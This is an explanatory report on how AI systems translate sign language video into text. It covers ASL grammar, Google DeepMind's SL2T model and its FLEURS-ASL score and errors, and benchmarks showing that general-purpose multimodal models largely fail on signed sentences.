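# Sign language translation failures and what they show about the limits of multimodal models

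## What is a sign language, and what must a translation system recover from video?

A sign language is a natural language that people produce with the hands, face and body and perceive by sight. According to the World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions*, there are more than 200 national sign languages, and more than 70 million people belong to the deaf communities that use them. The United Nations gives more than 300 languages for the same population. Both figures are estimates, and the federation says there is no official count of the world's deaf people. Sign language translation (SLT) means turning video of signing into text in a spoken language, for example American Sign Language (ASL) into written English. A system that does this is a multimodal model because it processes more than one kind of data, here video and text.

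Each sign language has its own grammar and history. American Sign Language (ASL) probably arose more than 200 years ago, when local sign languages mixed with French Sign Language, according to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. Its rules of word formation and word order differ from those of English. Britain and the United States share a spoken language, yet an American who knows ASL may not understand British Sign Language. People can also sign in the word order of the spoken language around them, which differs from using the sign language. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang et al., 2022) describes hearing interpreters on German television who slipped into German grammar under the pressure of a live weather forecast, so that some of their signing was closer to Signed German than to German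 Sign Language.

Software that translates signing therefore has a harder task than software that transcribes speech. A speech recogniser writes down the words it receives, in order and in the same language. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026), which announces the company's sign-language-to-text model, rejects the idea that signing is "English on the hands" and describes two separate difficulties. The model must produce text in another language with a different grammar, and before it can translate, it must track the hands, arms, torso, head and face, all moving at once.

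### How signing carries meaning

Linguists describe a single sign by four features: handshape, place, movement and orientation (which way the palm faces). Nielson and Mayberry (2025) illustrate them with the ASL sign PLEASE (sign names are conventionally written in capitals). The signer holds a flat hand against the chest, palm inward, and moves it in a circle. Changing the movement alone can turn PLEASE into HAPPY. In the examples from *Phonological development in American Sign Language-signing children*, KNOW and THINK differ only in handshape, while DISAPPOINT and THINK differ only in place, with DISAPPOINT at the chin and THINK at the forehead. These differences are comparable to the one between "pin" and "bin", and a camera has to capture them while the hand is moving.

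Signers use the face and head to express grammar. A nonmanual marker is a meaningful movement of the face, head or body, and in ASL it can be the only difference between two sentences. *Answering negative questions in American Sign Language* (Gonzalez, Henninger and Davidson, 2019) gives the example ZOE PLAY VIDEO-GAMES, which means that Zoe plays video games. With raised eyebrows, the same signs in the same order ask whether she does. The eyebrows need to rise only towards the end of the clause, so a fairly short stretch of video can determine whether the sentence is a statement or a question. A headshake alone can negate a sentence, so JOHN BUY HOUSE with a headshake means that John is not buying a house. Using the hand sign NOT without a headshake makes the sentence ungrammatical.

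Signers raise their eyebrows in surprise as well as to mark questions. Neidle (2016), in *Linguistics*, an encyclopedia entry on ASL syntax, explains that grammatical expressions start and stop abruptly, in step with the phrase they belong to, while emotional ones follow different patterns. Both can appear on the face at the same time, so a system can't identify a question from raised eyebrows alone.

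Yin, Moryossef and colleagues (2021), in *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing*, note that an ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, yet the two languages convey information at similar rates. Layering is part of the reason, since it lets signers say several things at once. One hand can sign "cup" while the other points at a particular cup, which together mean "that cup". A signer can also slow the movement of a verb to add the meaning "slowly".

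Signers use fingerspelling for names and for words that have no sign, spelling the written word letter by letter with their hands. Each letter of the ASL alphabet has its own handshape, and fluent signers form them quickly.

The area around the signer, called the signing space, works somewhat like a map. A signer can assign an absent person to a spot on the left and later point there to mean "she". Neidle shows how much grammar depends on these spots. Pointing to John's spot with an index finger means "he", and gesturing towards it with an open hand means "his". The verb GIVE moves from the giver's spot to the recipient's, so its path shows who gave to whom.

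Some signs appear in no dictionary because the signer builds them on the spot. In a classifier construction (also called a depicting sign), the handshape stands for a kind of thing and the movement shows what the thing does. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a signer shows a car swerving and crashing by making the handshape for a vehicle, weaving the hand through the air and having it hit something. The number of possible paths is unlimited. Signers also quote people by taking on their roles, which linguists call role shift. To report a conversation between a tall person and a short one, the signer shifts to one side and looks up for the short person's lines, then shifts to the other side and looks down for the tall person's.

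All this makes up a large part of ordinary signing. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027), a hearing and deaf team at the University of Surrey, report in their review *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* that lexical signs, the kind a dictionary lists, may account for less than 60% of what signers produce. A system that recognised every sign in the dictionary would still miss much of the message.

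### One sentence, layer by layer

In an invented example, an ASL signer says, "If Maya gives John the car, he'll drive carelessly and crash it." The signer spells M-A-Y-A and points to the left, then spells J-O-H-N and points to the right. The signer then signs CAR and GIVE, moving GIVE from left to right. The signer's eyebrows stay raised throughout this clause and drop when it ends. Next, one hand takes the handshape for a vehicle, moves from John's side, weaves, and hits the other hand. As it weaves, the tip of the tongue shows between the teeth, a mouth gesture that adds the meaning "carelessly" in ASL.

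A researcher who wanted to write this down would probably use glosses. A gloss is a written label, usually a capitalised word, that stands for one sign in its dictionary form. A plain gloss line for the sentence might read:

M-A-Y-A POINT J-O-H-N POINT CAR GIVE VEHICLE-CRASH

| What the signer does | What it means | What the gloss line keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Spells two names | Maya, John | Both names |
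| Points left, then right | Gives each person a place | The pointing, without the places |
| Signs CAR | The car | The sign |
| Moves GIVE from left to right | Maya gives, John receives | The verb, without its direction |
| Holds the eyebrows up through the first clause | "If" | Nothing |
| Starts the vehicle hand on John's side | John is the driver | Nothing |
| Weaves, then strikes the other hand | The car swerves and crashes | The crash |
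| Shows the tongue between the teeth | "Carelessly" | Nothing |

The most serious omission from the gloss line is the "if". ASL has a hand sign for it, but Neidle notes that the sign is optional because the face already marks the condition. Without the eyebrows, a warning about a possible accident reads as a report of one. The gloss also leaves unclear who gives and who receives. The order of the names suggests that Maya is the giver, but order is a weaker guide in ASL than in English because ASL can mark these roles in space, so the order can vary more. Anyone who translates from the gloss line has to guess the missing information from what seems likely.

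Linguists know this and have fuller conventions. Gonzalez and colleagues draw a line above the glosses to show how long a nonmanual marker lasts, and label it "brow-raise" or "headshake". An annotator could mark the "if" this way, and show the direction of GIVE with subscripts. Translation researchers have mostly used glosses that record much less. Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on translation to or from glosses, all of which used PHOENIX, a collection of German weather forecasts with a sign language interpreter. Its glosses cover mainly the hands, and the only nonmanual activity they record is mouthing, the silent forming of spoken words with the lips. Eight of the 14 papers did not adequately discuss what glosses leave out.

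Richer glosses would not easily solve the problem. Experts have to write them by hand, which is very slow, and each collection follows its own conventions, so researchers cannot simply pool them. Signers also generally do not read or write glosses in daily life. Even an accurate gloss still has to be translated. Müller and colleagues give an example from Swiss German Sign Language whose glosses, in English, are CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING. The sentence means that the children are happy because the holidays are near, and the reader has to know that WHY here introduces a reason rather than a question.

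### From video to sentence

Developers first have to choose the model's input. Raw video contains everything the signer did, along with the background, the lighting and the signer's identity. It is also bulky, and hard to anonymise because the face, which identifies the signer, is part of the grammar. The common alternative is pose landmarks, the coordinates of tracked points on the hands, face and body, which a separate program extracts from each frame. Google DeepMind's model works this way. The phone finds the points and sends only the coordinates to the company's server, so the video itself can be discarded. Landmarks also make a model less likely to learn what particular signers look like. The drawback, as Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues point out, is that every mistake by the tracking program becomes a mistake in the input.

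How much information a frame can hold depends on how the developers encode it. *SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each frame of signing as 230 numbers: 216 for the three-dimensional positions of 72 joints, four for the movement and height of the body as a whole, and ten for the facial expression. It records positions instead of joint angles so that the list directly captures relationships such as how close an index finger is to the nose. That distance represents place, one of the four features above. Any information from the eyebrows has to fit into the ten numbers for the face.

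*Toward Real-Time Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (Nguyen Doan, July 2026) describes a system built largely from ready-made parts, which makes the remaining stages easy to see. The system first tracks the hands, face and upper body in each frame, then uses the tracked points to crop small square images of each hand and the face. An image model called DINOv2 turns each crop into 384 numbers that summarise features such as finger positions and expression. The system represents the upper body only by coordinates for the nose, shoulders, elbows and wrists.

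The next component, the visual encoder, relates the separate frames to one another over time. Nguyen Doan used SHuBERT, which earlier researchers had trained on about 1,000 hours of ASL video without any translations. They hid parts of the signing and had the model predict what kind of hand, face or body configuration belonged in the gap, and this taught it regularities of ASL. SHuBERT merges the four streams (left hand, right hand, face, body) and produces 768 numbers for each moment, based partly on what comes before and after it in the sentence. Context matters because two signs may share a handshape and differ only in the path the hand takes.

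Finally, a small connecting layer converts the encoder's numbers into the form that a text decoder takes as input, and the decoder writes the English sentence piece by piece. The decoder is ByT5, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Nguyen Doan left SHuBERT unchanged and trained only the connecting layer and some small additions to ByT5, using 7,000 clips of instructional video paired with English sentences. The finished program translates a whole utterance at once rather than sign by sign. It treats the utterance as over when the hands have been out of the picture for 0.4 seconds, lowered for 0.5 seconds or nearly still for 0.9 seconds.

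In the sentence about Maya and John, the eyebrows are in the face image, so this chain can preserve the "if" as long as the encoder follows their rise and fall and the decoder has seen enough conditionals to connect the pattern with the English word. The crash is harder to preserve because the close-up of the hand shows the vehicle handshape but not where the hand is. Only the wrist coordinates record the weaving path and the starting point on John's side, and the encoder has to combine them with the handshape.

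A pretrained decoder also brings a language prior, the probabilities it assigns to text before it processes the input. The prior normally helps by making the output grammatical and the word choices sensible. But if the "if" in a signed sentence about a possible accident is lost before decoding, the same prior will still produce a fluent English sentence that reports the accident as fact.

### With glosses or without

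Many systems add a stage between the encoder and the decoder, in which a recogniser predicts a sequence of glosses from the video. A second model then translates the glosses into a sentence. Glosses suit recognition because they follow the order of the signs, whereas the words of the spoken sentence often do not; *SignRAG* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason early systems relied on them. Developers usually train the recogniser with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs only the ordered list of glosses for a clip, not the time at which each sign begins. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the ways that list could align with the frames. Translating the glosses is then a text-to-text task, for which good tools already existed.

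A strict gloss-based system cannot recover what the glosses leave out. If the recogniser passes on the line M-A-Y-A POINT J-O-H-N POINT CAR GIVE VEHICLE-CRASH, the second model gets no information about the signer's eyebrows. Less strict designs use glosses only as an extra training target for the encoder, so other visual information can still reach the decoder. They still need video with both glosses and translations, and little of it exists. The version of PHOENIX that translation researchers use has 11 hours, while YouTube-ASL, a collection of web videos with English captions but no glosses, has 984 hours.

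A gloss-free model, such as Nguyen Doan's or Google DeepMind's, translates signing into text without predicting glosses first. Google DeepMind's developers argue that glosses impose an artificial limit on vocabulary and that quality without them can grow directly with the amount of data. But a gloss-free model must learn which stretch of video corresponds to which word without being shown, and signs and words rarely match one to one or in the same order. *SignFLIP* (2026) recounts that gloss-free models lagged behind gloss-based ones at first for this reason, until larger datasets and better pretraining improved them. One common form of pretraining is contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give a clip and its translation similar internal representations, and mismatched clips and sentences dissimilar ones.

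The data argument for dropping glosses is strong, but the grammatical argument is weaker. A gloss-free design removes only one of the places where information from the face and the signing space gets lost. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues find that most leading systems do not represent eyebrow position, head tilt or body posture as separate inputs, and models without glosses can still misread the face and mishandle classifiers.

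Around 1990, researchers put data gloves and motion trackers on signers, which measured the hands precisely but could not capture eyebrow movements. Later that decade, cameras began to replace the gloves, and researchers started applying statistical methods from speech recognition to continuous signing. Much of the work that followed concentrated on isolated sign recognition, in which a model names the one sign in a short, trimmed clip. In 2018, Necati Cihan Camgöz and colleagues recast the task as translation, using a neural network that learns to produce whole sentences from signing video. They also introduced the PHOENIX translation data, which others used for years. Their 2020 system used the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, but still learned from glosses. Gloss-free models became more common from about 2023. Most of them have used decoders from the T5 family,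 which includes ByT5, and more recent ones attach the signing encoder to a much larger language model.

Researchers usually measure progress by comparing a system's output with a reference translation using two scores, BLEU-4 and BLEURT. BLEU-4 counts how many of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference, and lowers the result if the output is too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and a correct translation in different words can score badly. BLEURT is a trained language model that estimates how close the output is in meaning to the reference, so a paraphrase can score well. Neither score reliably separates a harmless error from one that reverses the meaning. Nguyen Doan's system got 15.9 on BLEU and 44.7 on BLEURT for the same 1,751 test clips, but these numbers can't be compared with each other because the scales are different.

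## How well does the best system translate in 2026, and what does it get wrong?

The highest-scoring sign language translation system in 2026 is SL2T (sign-language-to-text), which Google DeepMind released in August. The company describes it as the first sign language AI in a consumer product. SL2T translates ASL into written English in two phone apps. In Gboard, Google's keyboard app, a deaf user can sign a message or a web search instead of typing it. In Live Transcribe, which captions what another person is saying, the user can sign a reply. The feature launched on the Pixel 11. Google extended it to a handful of other recent phones on 1 December (Schenck, 2026, *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*).

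On the Pixel 11, users sign to the front camera with one hand or two, and the English appears in real time (Yuan 2026, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*). The phone runs only the tracking program, MediaPipe Holistic, and SL2T translates on Google's server.

The largest change from earlier systems is the amount of training data. *YouTube-ASL* (Uthus, Tanzer and Georg, 2023) introduced about 1,000 hours of captioned ASL video, and *YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2024) followed with more than 3,000 hours in over 25 sign languages. Google DeepMind trained SL2T on over 100,000 hours in more than 50 sign languages. Roughly a quarter of that, or about 25,000 hours, is ASL. The developers found that a model trained on all the languages together did better than models trained on one, and they think this is because it learns structures that the languages share. They give no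 figures for the comparison, and they don't say where most of the footage came from or how much of it came with translations.

Signing to a phone is awkward because one hand is usually holding it. The developers worked on one-handed signing, fairness to left-handed signers, and the delay before text appears. They also worked on stopping the model from writing text when nobody is signing, which suggests that this was a problem during development. One-handed signing can remove information before the model gets any input. In the sentence about Maya and John, the vehicle hand crashes into the other hand, and a signer holding a phone would have to show the crash some other way.

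Yuan writes that SL2T analyses facial expressions as well as hands and body, but it can only analyse what the landmarks record. In *FLEURS-ASL*, Tanzer (2024) called modelling from such landmarks "a fundamentally flawed approach in general", partly because they do not capture the tongue and partly because the tracker cannot handle people with atypical hands or fingers. Tanzer has since become one of SL2T's core developers, and SL2T uses the same tracker. In the example sentence, the tip of the tongue meant "carelessly". Unless the tracker has changed, SL2T would have to infer that word from the lips around the tongue or from context.

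### Seventy points on FLEURS-ASL

Google DeepMind reports that SL2T scores 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, well above any earlier result. The score is zero-shot, meaning the developers did not train the model on the benchmark's videos.

Tanzer built FLEURS-ASL on FLORES, a set of English sentences from Wikipedia that other researchers had already translated into about 200 written languages. The project recruited five Certified Deaf Interpreters, who are deaf or hard-of-hearing professionals with native or near-native fluency in ASL and an interpreting qualification. It chose them from many candidates after they passed a paid trial on one article. They spent an estimated five to six hours preparing for every hour they recorded, and together they produced 1,749 sentences, about seven and a half hours of video.

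FLEURS-ASL was made with unusual care. For How2Sign, the older standard test for ASL, hearing interpreters and deaf signers translated instructional videos live after looking them over once. The quality varies considerably from signer to signer. Half of the clips last about five seconds or less, so some make little sense out of context. The median clip in FLEURS-ASL is about 13 seconds long.

Tanzer told the interpreters to sign as if the text had started out in ASL, but to keep the sentences in their original order. Where the English was ambiguous, they were to sign as though the viewer already knew what was meant. If a sentence began with "he", for example, the interpreter pointed without specifying gender. This makes the signing natural, but some words in the English reference cannot be recovered from the clip, because a pointing sign does not distinguish "he" from "she".

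Tanzer then had one native deaf signer, who had a professional background in sign language education, translate the signing back into English. The test used 40 clips, each a single sentence, taken from eight randomly chosen articles for each of the five interpreters. The translator could replay a clip and slow it down, but saw it without the rest of the article, much as a model does. After translating each clip, the translator watched the whole article and translated that too. The translations of the 40 separate sentences scored 64.6 BLEURT and 13.0 BLEU.

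Most of the human translator's translations read well despite a BLEU score of 13 out of 100, since English translated into ASL and back rarely keeps the same words. But some mistakes were serious. The translator read "6,500" as "2,500" because the angle of the interpreter's hand made it look as if only two fingers were raised. "Argentine Theatre" became "guitar theater". In one reference, US troops would be leaving Syria, but the translator wrote that they would go overseas to Syria. The translator corrected this after watching the whole article, but still wrote "Iraqi" instead of "Iranian" Revolution.

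### Has SL2T overtaken human translators?

The human's score and SL2T's score come from the same part of the benchmark, sd-test. Tanzer drew the human's 40 sentences from it, and Google DeepMind reports SL2T's score of 70 on it. The "sd" stands for "signer-dependent", meaning the same five interpreters appear in the training and test portions. This overlap doesn't affect a system that never trained on the benchmark.

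| Translator | Conditions on FLEURS-ASL | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model (2024) | The human's 40 sentences | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's model (2024) | Zero-shot | 37.2 |
| Tanzer's model (2024) | After further training on videos of the same five interpreters | 42.2 |
| Native deaf signer (2024) | 40 sentences from sd-test | 64.6 |
| SL2T (2026) | Zero-shot on sd-test | 70 |

The gain over the 2024 models is too large for sampling issues to explain. A score of 70 should not be taken to mean that the system conveyed 70% of the content, because GPT-4o (first row) scored 32.2 even though Tanzer found that it had no meaningful understanding of ASL.

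The lead over the human is 5.4 points, but the human's own average ranged from 60.6 to 68.5 depending on which interpreter was signing, with eight sentences per interpreter. Tanzer warns that the human score is not perfectly comparable with the model scores, because the sample is small and may not be representative. The score also comes from one person, who was told not to "agonize too much" over the task.

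BLEURT also compares the output with the English text the interpreter started from, so a translator who faithfully reports what the interpreter signed loses points wherever the interpreter rephrased. The human translator's scores loosely fit this. They were 63.4, 67.6 and 68.5 on clips of the three interpreters who tended to stay close to English word order, and 60.6 and 63.1 on clips of the two who restructured sentences more freely. Tanzer attributes the variation to how deeply each interpreter reworked the text, and to things like the amount of fingerspelling, rather than to quality.

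SL2T's training data may also overlap with the test. The FLORES sentences have been public for years, and Tanzer notes that language models may have been trained on the English references. The interpreters may appear in public video. Tanzer preferred candidates who were not prolific on YouTube but could not require this, because few people are qualified. Google DeepMind does not discuss either possibility in its announcement. The sample translations it published paraphrase the references, some quite loosely, which is some evidence against simple recall, but there are only five.

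A score of 70 still puts SL2T in roughly the same range as a competent deaf translator on single sentences from encyclopedia articles, signed by professionals against a clean background. A system can score in that range and still lose content, because the human translator lost content too and one missing noun barely changes an average over many sentences. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) confirms, for another leading ASL model, that tests of particular grammatical structures reveal distinctions BLEURT misses.

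### The published errors, one by one

Google DeepMind published five SL2T translations beside the English originals, with a list of remaining errors. Two are accurate, one about the geography of the Cook Islands and one about income tax in federal countries. Most of the errors are in a sentence about a prehistoric animal. The original describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that people believe walked upright on two legs and had claws like a velociraptor's.

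In SL2T's translation, the animal eats "grey". The interpreter evidently fingerspelled P-R-E-Y, and the model misread the first letter. That mistake is understandable at the speed of fluent fingerspelling, but it is odd that the language prior did not correct it, since "eats prey" is far more likely in English than "eats grey". The model seems to have given more weight to the video than to the language prior. This is arguably the better kind of error, because readers can tell that something went wrong and may even guess the right word.

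The translation omits the claws entirely, which is a worse loss. Google DeepMind attributes this to classifier depictions, so the interpreter probably showed the claws by shaping the hands instead of using a dictionary sign. Without the claws, the velociraptor comparison was applied to the wrong feature. In SL2T's version the animal "walks on two legs like a velociraptor", but the original compared the animals' claws, not how they walked. The new sentence is fluent and plausible, so someone who had only the English would have no reason to doubt it. SL2T also changed "bird" to "creature", which Google DeepMind does not mention.

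SL2T also gets tense wrong. It puts the extinct animal in the present and, in a report of a rugby tournament, writes "start" instead of "kicked off". ASL verbs do not generally change form for past and present. Signers establish the time once, so a sentence cut out of an article may hold no clue about when anything happened. In those cases the error is due as much to the test as to the model. Context seems to help only a little, at least for older systems. When Tanzer gave the 2024 model the preceding text, its zero-shot score rose from 37.2 to 38.3. The problem also affects phone users, since a short signed message may have no surrounding text. A friend could read "the games start at 10" instead of "the games started at 10" and arrive a day late.

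Google DeepMind also lists passive constructions, without an example. The translations mostly kept the passives in the five published sentences. Tax that governments "levied" in the original was still "collected" in the translation, which didn't say by whom. The risk with passives is presumably that the model adds an actor the signer left out, or swaps the person who did something with the person it happened to. As the example of Maya and John showed, ASL can convey much of that information through the direction of a movement.

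The list also includes rare signs, again without an example. In FLEURS-ASL, one interpreter liked to use less common signs for cities and countries, such as the sign British signers use for England instead of the traditional ASL one. A gloss-free model has no fixed vocabulary, so it can in principle learn such signs, but it is unlikely to do so from very few examples.

One further change is not on Google DeepMind's list. The last of the five originals says that your great-grandchildren may one day stand on an alien world and wonder about their ancient ancestors. It ends with a question mark, but SL2T's version ends with a full stop. This may not be an error, because the original is barely a question and the interpreter may well not have signed it as one. The video would show whether they did. In ordinary messages, though, the difference between "you're coming" and "you're coming?" matters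 a great deal, and in ASL the eyebrows may be the only thing that marks it.

Google DeepMind calls these errors occasional but gives no rate, and it is impossible to tell how often any of them occurs from five sentences chosen by the company.

### What Google says the tool is for

Google DeepMind set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of deaf organisations and outside experts, and they jointly wrote an impact report on the capabilities and limitations of SL2T in Gboard and Live Transcribe. Glenn (2026) reports the restriction on its use in the headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. On any ordinary reading, that excludes medical consultations, police interviews and court hearings.

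The two uses Google chose mostly fit this. According to Now Toronto, Gboard users can switch from signing to typing to correct the text before they send it, so the signer is the first to check the message. This protects people who read English comfortably, but Google DeepMind points out that deaf people's reading proficiency varies greatly. Signers know what the text should say, but if they only skim it, they would catch "grey" more easily than a missing pair of claws.

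Live Transcribe offers less protection against translation errors because Google intends it for casual face-to-face conversation, where the other person may read and respond to the words as soon as they appear. A wrong tense or a lost negation can affect the next few exchanges before anybody notices.

SL2T translates signing into text but can't translate into signing, so a deaf person using it has to read captions for everything the other person says. A human interpreter works in both directions and can also stop to ask what the signer meant. Press coverage has been less precise about these differences. Schenck told readers of Android Authority, a technology site, that their phone was ready to be an "on-demand ASL interpreter" if they ever needed one.

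### Rivals and outside tests

No other system has a published score close to SL2T's, partly because the systems are scored on different tests. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) lists results on How2Sign, where a specialised research model called Uni-Sign reaches 49.4 BLEURT. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no How2Sign score for SL2T. Comparing 49.4 with SL2T's 70 would exaggerate the gap, because How2Sign is harder for people too. Earlier work cited by Tanzer put a human translator at about 56.6 BLEURT on How2Sign, eight points lower than on FLEURS-ASL. Uni-Sign did have the advantage of training on How2Sign, though, and some signers appear in both its training and test portions.

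MultiLingual's *Google Unveils On-Device Sign Language Model for Translators and LSPs* describes SignGemma, another Google model, which runs on the device instead of on a server. Google reported training it on more than 10,000 hours of ASL video with English transcripts, about a tenth of SL2T's total, and opened a limited preview to developers, researchers and members of the deaf community. Other companies are interested, though that doesn't mean they are close to releasing a product. Boston University's *The First SLxAI Summit on Sign Language Technology* records that teams from Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA joined Google DeepMind at a meeting in April 2026, where most of the 220 participants were deaf.

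No one outside Google appears to have published a measured test of SL2T between its launch and early December 2026, so the outside evidence consists of demonstrations. Keverenge (2026), in *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo*, reports on a Reddit video in which the feature keeps up with someone signing in front of the phone. The video is decent evidence that the delay is tolerable outside a launch event, but poor evidence of accuracy, because a viewer who doesn't know ASL can judge only whether the English sounds sensible, and a language model's English nearly always does. Tanzer complained in 2024 about people who tried a few clips on general-purpose models and announced that the models understood signing, when the context had revealed the answer or the translation was completely wrong.

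A good outside test would also need to differ from FLEURS-ASL. As Tanzer acknowledges, the benchmark has no dialogue, few sentences in the first or second person and no vocabulary particular to deaf life. Its interpreters signed translated English in professional recording conditions. People who sign to a phone will mostly say "I" and "you" and ask questions, in whatever light they have and often with one hand. The score of 70 is very weak evidence of how well SL2T would translate this kind of signing.

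## Can general-purpose multimodal models understand signing?

SL2T does one job and runs on only a few phones, so anyone else with a signed clip may well try a general-purpose multimodal model such as GPT or Gemini. These models were built to handle text, images and video of all kinds, with no special provision for signing. GPT-4o failed at ASL in Tanzer's 2024 test. Newer models do better than chance on most tests of single signs, but they remain well behind people and still fail almost completely on whole sentences.

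Four studies have tested general-purpose multimodal models on signing zero-shot. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models signs from Chinese National Sign Language, with four possible meanings for each. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík and colleagues, 2026) showed models clips of single ASL signs from the standard WLASL300 dataset and had them produce the gloss, at first with no options to choose from. *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues, 2025) used 96 signs from Sign Language of the Netherlands to test whether models can describe a sign's form and infer its meaning from how it looks. *SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) had models translate whole sentences, then checked whether the translations contained the answers to 2,350 questions.

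| Test and date of the scores | Task | Chance | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSL-bench, April 2026 | Pick a sign's meaning from four, from video | 25% | 97% | GPT-5, 56.7% |
| WLASL300, April 2026 | Name an ASL sign, no options | Close to 0 | Not measured | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24.4% |
| WLASL300, April 2026 | Name an ASL sign, all 300 answers listed | 0.3% | Not measured | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.3% |
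| Visual Iconicity Challenge, 2026 update | Describe a sign's form | About 29% | 79% (hearing non-signers) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72.5% |
| Visual Iconicity Challenge, 2026 update | Pick a sign's meaning from 96 | 1% | 59% (deaf signer of another sign language), 42% (hearing non-signers) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.2% |
| SLU-2K, June 2026 | Translate a sentence well enough to answer a question with five options | 20% | Not measured | Gemini 3 Flash, 7.4% |

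### The same sign as text, picture and video

Zhao and colleagues prepared 6,707 signs from China's official sign language dictionary in three forms: a written description of how to make the sign, the dictionary's illustration, and a video of someone signing it. Models get one form at a time. Three sign language students, one of them deaf or hard of hearing, answered the same kind of question for 1,500 of the signs and averaged about 97% with each form.

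The models scored highest with text descriptions, lower with illustrations and lowest with video. GPT-5 got 89.6%, 67.0% and 56.7% respectively, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in second place, got 84.8%, 61.1% and 48.4%.

The models easily pick the right answer for the sign "laptop" from a written description that mentions striking keys, but they chose "because" when shown a video of a signer miming opening a laptop and typing. In the reasoning published by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro described one flat hand resting on the back of the other like a foundation, and took a foundation to suggest a reason. It ruled out "laptop" because it expected that sign to be more dynamic and to imitate opening and closing the machine, which is close to what the signer was doing. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described hands that cross. Another model's published reasoning does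 not describe any movement. According to a caption in the paper, the models recognised the typing, but the printed reasoning does not mention it.

The text score is less impressive than it looks, because a written description can come close to stating the answer. Zhao and colleagues' example for the Plough describes the hand as imitating the shape of the Big Dipper, which is the same group of stars. A model could match the two by knowing some astronomy, without knowing any sign language. GPT-5 may have had little knowledge of signing to begin with, so its drop from 89.6% to 56.7% does not show that it loses such knowledge when it has to use its vision.

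The video score may also be inflated because the three wrong options are random, and a rough impression of a sign can be enough to rule out "warrior" and "summon". Zhao and colleagues checked this by giving Qwen-VL-Plus, another Alibaba model, wrong options that were close in meaning to the right one. Its text score dropped from 72.4% to 64.3%, while its video score stayed at about 32%. They concluded that random options are good enough, but the video score was already close to the 25% expected by chance, so it had little room to fall. Testing GPT-5 this way would have been more informative.

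When Zhao and colleagues removed the options, the answers were much worse. They gave two models a short clip that means "The weather is very nice today, neither cold nor hot." Gemini 3 Pro answered "forget", explaining that a finger at the temple stands for memory and a hand waving outwards erases it. GPT-5.1 found a raised index finger in a few extracted frames and answered that the clip means the number one. Both models gave a sensible interpretation of one moment but missed the rest of the sentence, which contains several signs.

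SLU-2K measures this failure on a larger scale. Its questions cover seven categories (actions, locations, numbers, objects, people, time and weather) and come from PHOENIX, a collection of signed German weather forecasts, and CSL-Daily, a collection of signed everyday Chinese sentences. The model under test translates the clip, and a separate language model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2, uses the translation to choose one of five answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.4% on the German questions and 5.9% on the Chinese ones, and a small Qwen model scored 5.5% on both.

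These scores are well below the 20% that random choice would give, though Testa and colleagues call them near-random. The gap probably comes from how the team selected its questions. It kept only questions that language models got wrong without seeing the sentence, and one of those models was DeepSeek, which also answers the questions in the test. If a translation contains nothing useful, DeepSeek is in almost the same position as during selection and will tend to repeat its wrong answer. A score of 6% is therefore consistent with a translation that has no usable content, and 20% is the wrong baseline. Two specialist systems trained on these collections scored between 56.7% and 75.2%, so the clips do contain the answers.

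### How many frames does a sign get?

General-purpose models process video as a sample of still frames, usually a sparse one. Google's *Video understanding*, part of its developer documentation, gives one frame per second as the default for all Gemini models. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to such documentation, shows the same default on 1 September 2026. Zhao and colleagues describe two frames per second as the default in many tests of video understanding.

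Clips in CNSL-bench average 97 frames at 24 frames per second, or about four seconds. Much of that is probably the hands rising and returning to rest, so comparing signs of different lengths gives a better estimate of how long a gesture takes. Signs made of one gesture average 3.7 seconds and signs made of four average 5.7, so each extra gesture adds about two-thirds of a second. Fingerspelling is faster. If we assume, for illustration, that a signer spells five letters a second, each letter lasts 0.2 seconds.

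| Frames per second | Whole clip (4 s) | One gesture (0.66 s) | One fingerspelled letter (0.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gemini's default) | 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| 24 | 97 | 16 | 5 |

At Gemini's default of one frame per second, a general-purpose model would get 13 stills of a 13-second sentence, the median length in FLEURS-ASL. It would miss some gestures entirely and get a single still of others. A single still cannot show movement, which is the only difference between PLEASE and HAPPY in ASL. The word P-R-E-Y, whose first letter SL2T misread, would take 0.8 seconds to spell, so the model would get at most one of its four letters.

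Google now also offers what it calls agentic video understanding on several of its smaller Flash models. The model moves around the recording and changes the frame rate to suit the question. The gains Google reports are on long recordings. This might help with signing, but the model would have to detect that it needed more frames, and a still of someone with a raised hand doesn't show that any movement is missing.

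Developers can also supply more frames themselves, up to a point. Zhao and colleagues capped GPT models at 50 frames per clip because of a limit in OpenAI's interface. Fifty frames cover five seconds at ten frames per second, but a 13-second sentence would get fewer than four frames per second.

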